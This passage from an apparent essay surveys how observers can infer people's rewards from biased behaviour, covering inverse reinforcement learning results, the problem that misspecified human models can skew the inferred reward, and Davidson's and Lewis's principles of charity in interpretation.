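An observer can learn how a person plans by watching her pursue a goal the observer already knows. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small rewards along the way. Each kind also had a version that made random mistakes. A neural network learned to imitate one kind of person in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

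Shah and colleagues also tried a method that used no known rewards but assumed people are close to rational. The network started as a nearly perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together until they fit the behavior. The table shows how much of the available reward a system would get by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of people.

| How the observer models the person | Share of the available reward |
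|---|---|
| Assumes she always acts optimally | 67% |
| Assumes she follows the logit rule | 80% |
| Learns her biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns biases and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learns biases and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model. The last row shows the theorem in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that a person who plans the same way in every task could still be minimizing −R, so observing many tasks isn't enough. Without a rational starting point, the network learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted what they would do when the walls moved better than the version that started from a rational planner. For people who made no mistakes, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the other version. Good predictions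 are therefore not evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

The neural network also planned imprecisely, which hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. For people who made no mistakes, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for a planner learned using known rewards.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without modeling the planner. The network recovered nearly all the reward in Shah and colleagues' grid worlds. In a simulated robotics task, it learned how to pick up and place an object from gestures that only reached toward the goal. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards.

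The network could even learn from demonstrators who always reached for the wrong place, if the error was systematic enough to reverse. In principle, the same approach could distinguish R from −R. But it depends on knowing the rewards in the training data, and on the behavior being of the same kind in training and in use. People may not meet the second condition. The consistency of Chen and colleagues' shoppers depended largely on the task, so a designer's biases in a test game might not be the ones that affect her work.

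Researchers can set the rewards of simulated people, but they have to make assumptions about the rewards of real people. Someone who earns points in a game may also want to finish early or impress the experimenter. *Human irrationality* raises this objection to datasets that pair people's behavior with their supposed rewards, arguing that researchers who are wrong about the biases in people's behavior or reports will also be wrong about the rewards.

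Inferring both reward and attention from the same behavior remains difficult. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reliably recovers how simulated agents direct their attention, but only when the reward is known, and leaves inferring the two together to future work.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The assumption that people are close to rational rules out −R, and it can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is one that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Using those preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

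However, this assumption favors the wrong answer whenever a bias looks like a preference. A designer who values a metre at 1.5 minutes and ignores defaults is more rational than one who values it at 3.5 minutes and gives in to them. An observer who has seen only one default and prefers the more rational explanation will infer the first designer.

Taken to its extreme, the assumption treats every action as intentional. If a reward gives one point for whatever the designer actually does in each situation and nothing for anything else, she is perfectly rational by that standard, whatever she does. The observer therefore also has to limit which rewards are plausible, for example by assuming that she cares only about distance and time.

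### Asking the designer

Asking her is more direct. If she says she accepted the narrow route only because the software had already selected it, most people would take that as good evidence of a mistake. But her answer is also behavior, and a strange enough planner could explain any answer, so the observer has to assume that her reports are usually sincere and accurate.

This assumption is modest and probably worth making, but people's judgments of their own choices also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer to a decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In another study, the order of questions affected how people assessed their own values. A designer's account of her mistakes may therefore depend partly on who asks her and how.

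### What the right model is worth

A person's biases can help an observer who somehow knows what they are. As with the random slips discussed earlier, some systematic biases can make choices more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of departure from rationality in small random environments. With enough data and a correct model of the person, an observer could learn more about the reward from all but one of them than from perfectly rational behavior.

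They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her shortsightedness revealed her preference and raised the typical probability the observer gave to the true reward from about 25% to 50%.

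This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the observer already knows the planner. When the observer instead treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behavior. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better. This is encouraging because no one can model a real person exactly.

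### How much damage a small error does

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the observer assumes and the observer can still infer a reward very far from the true one.

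The proof constructs a person whose behavior differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happens to see. This is a very unlucky coincidence, so Hong and colleagues also ask what happens under milder conditions. They assume that only one reward fits best and that behavior responds smoothly to it. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

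(2/c) · D

where D measures how far the person's behavior differs from the model in the situations she encounters, and c measures how sharply her behavior depends on the parameters. Halving the error in the model then halves this limit.

In their simulations, better models of the person led to better estimates of the reward. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play toward a policy that imitated the players, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. But they only had to infer the pad's location, which is much easier than inferring a set of trade-offs.

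Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that many rewards usually fit the same behavior, and that two rewards with nearly the same parameters can lead to completely different behavior. They instead compare how two rewards rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what happens after each action, even by an arbitrarily small amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

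The two-room example shows how this can happen. The designer's discount factor seemed to be 0.9, and one reward that fit her choices gave 1.39 for any action that sent the robot to room A. Suppose the observer adds 900 for every action that sends the robot to room B and subtracts 1,000 for every action that starts there. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 1,000 on the next step is equivalent to losing 900 now, so the two changes cancel out and the new reward fits her choices equally well. But if her discount factor is really 0.89, the later loss offsets only 890 of the 900. The changes then add a net gain of 10 for going to room B, and a system that maximizes this reward with the correct discount factor will choose the wrong room.

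An observer who considered only rewards between −10 and 10 would never have inferred this one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such limits might avoid some of their negative results if the true reward falls within them. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues describe what happens when other assumptions have excluded the strange rewards, and Skalse and Abate show how much depends on those assumptions.

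A wrong value of β mattered a lot with only three route choices. Skalse and Abate note that, unlike errors in some other parameters, it does no harm when the observer knows the whole policy, because it only rescales the reward.

Recent results are also mixed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who are slightly mistaken about their objective, or whose behavior is either more random or less random than the learner assumes. If a reward close to the true one explains an expert's behavior, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the expert does. This is reassuring about small mistakes, but a default that changes the apparent value of a metre from 3.5 minutes to 1.5 introduces a larger one.

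*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies agents that learn from the payoffs of their choices. An agent that records its payoffs in a biased way can behave exactly like an unbiased agent whose options really have different payoffs. An observer who sees only their actions can't tell the two agents apart, however long they continue.

### Charity as evidence or stipulation

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker without knowing her language or her beliefs. What she says depends on both her beliefs and the meaning of her words, just as a designer's decisions depend on both her reward and her planner. Davidson proposed interpreting her speech and behavior as a whole, under a *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that her beliefs are mostly true and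 consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

David Lewis posed a similar problem, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis thought that an interpretation should make Karl's behavior rational, but later argued that this wasn't enough, because one can turn a sensible set of beliefs and desires into a perverse set that fits the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved much the same thing about planners and rewards. Lewis's solution also resembles a normative assumption. He preferred interpretations that give people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their lives.

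We rely on charity to judge what people appear to want, so we can't establish the principle from experience by noting that they often get it. To test it independently, we would have to know people's desires without interpreting them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

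Davidson argued that charity is required, because if we can't find a mostly reasonable pattern in a creature's behavior, we have no basis for saying that it has beliefs or desires at all. On this view, it makes little sense to say that the designer wants −R and always fails, because part of wanting something is tending to bring it about. This seems a good reply to the extreme cases, but it helps less with the ordinary ones, since the designer is mostly reasonable whether she values a metre at 1.5 minutes or values it at 3.5 minutes and dislikes changing defaults.

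Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* allows for more error. An interpreter who follows it looks for the connections between beliefs, desires and circumstances that we would expect in people like ourselves, which can include predictable mistakes. Research on bias then becomes relevant, because if most people follow defaults they later regret, the designer may well do the same. But people don't all judge behavior by the same standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

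Charity therefore seems to be partly a stipulation. Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before data can show how often designers make one. Defining intent as what a designer would stand by leaves that decision to her. This is sensible for a system meant to serve her, but it is also a normative assumption that observing more of her decisions can't confirm.
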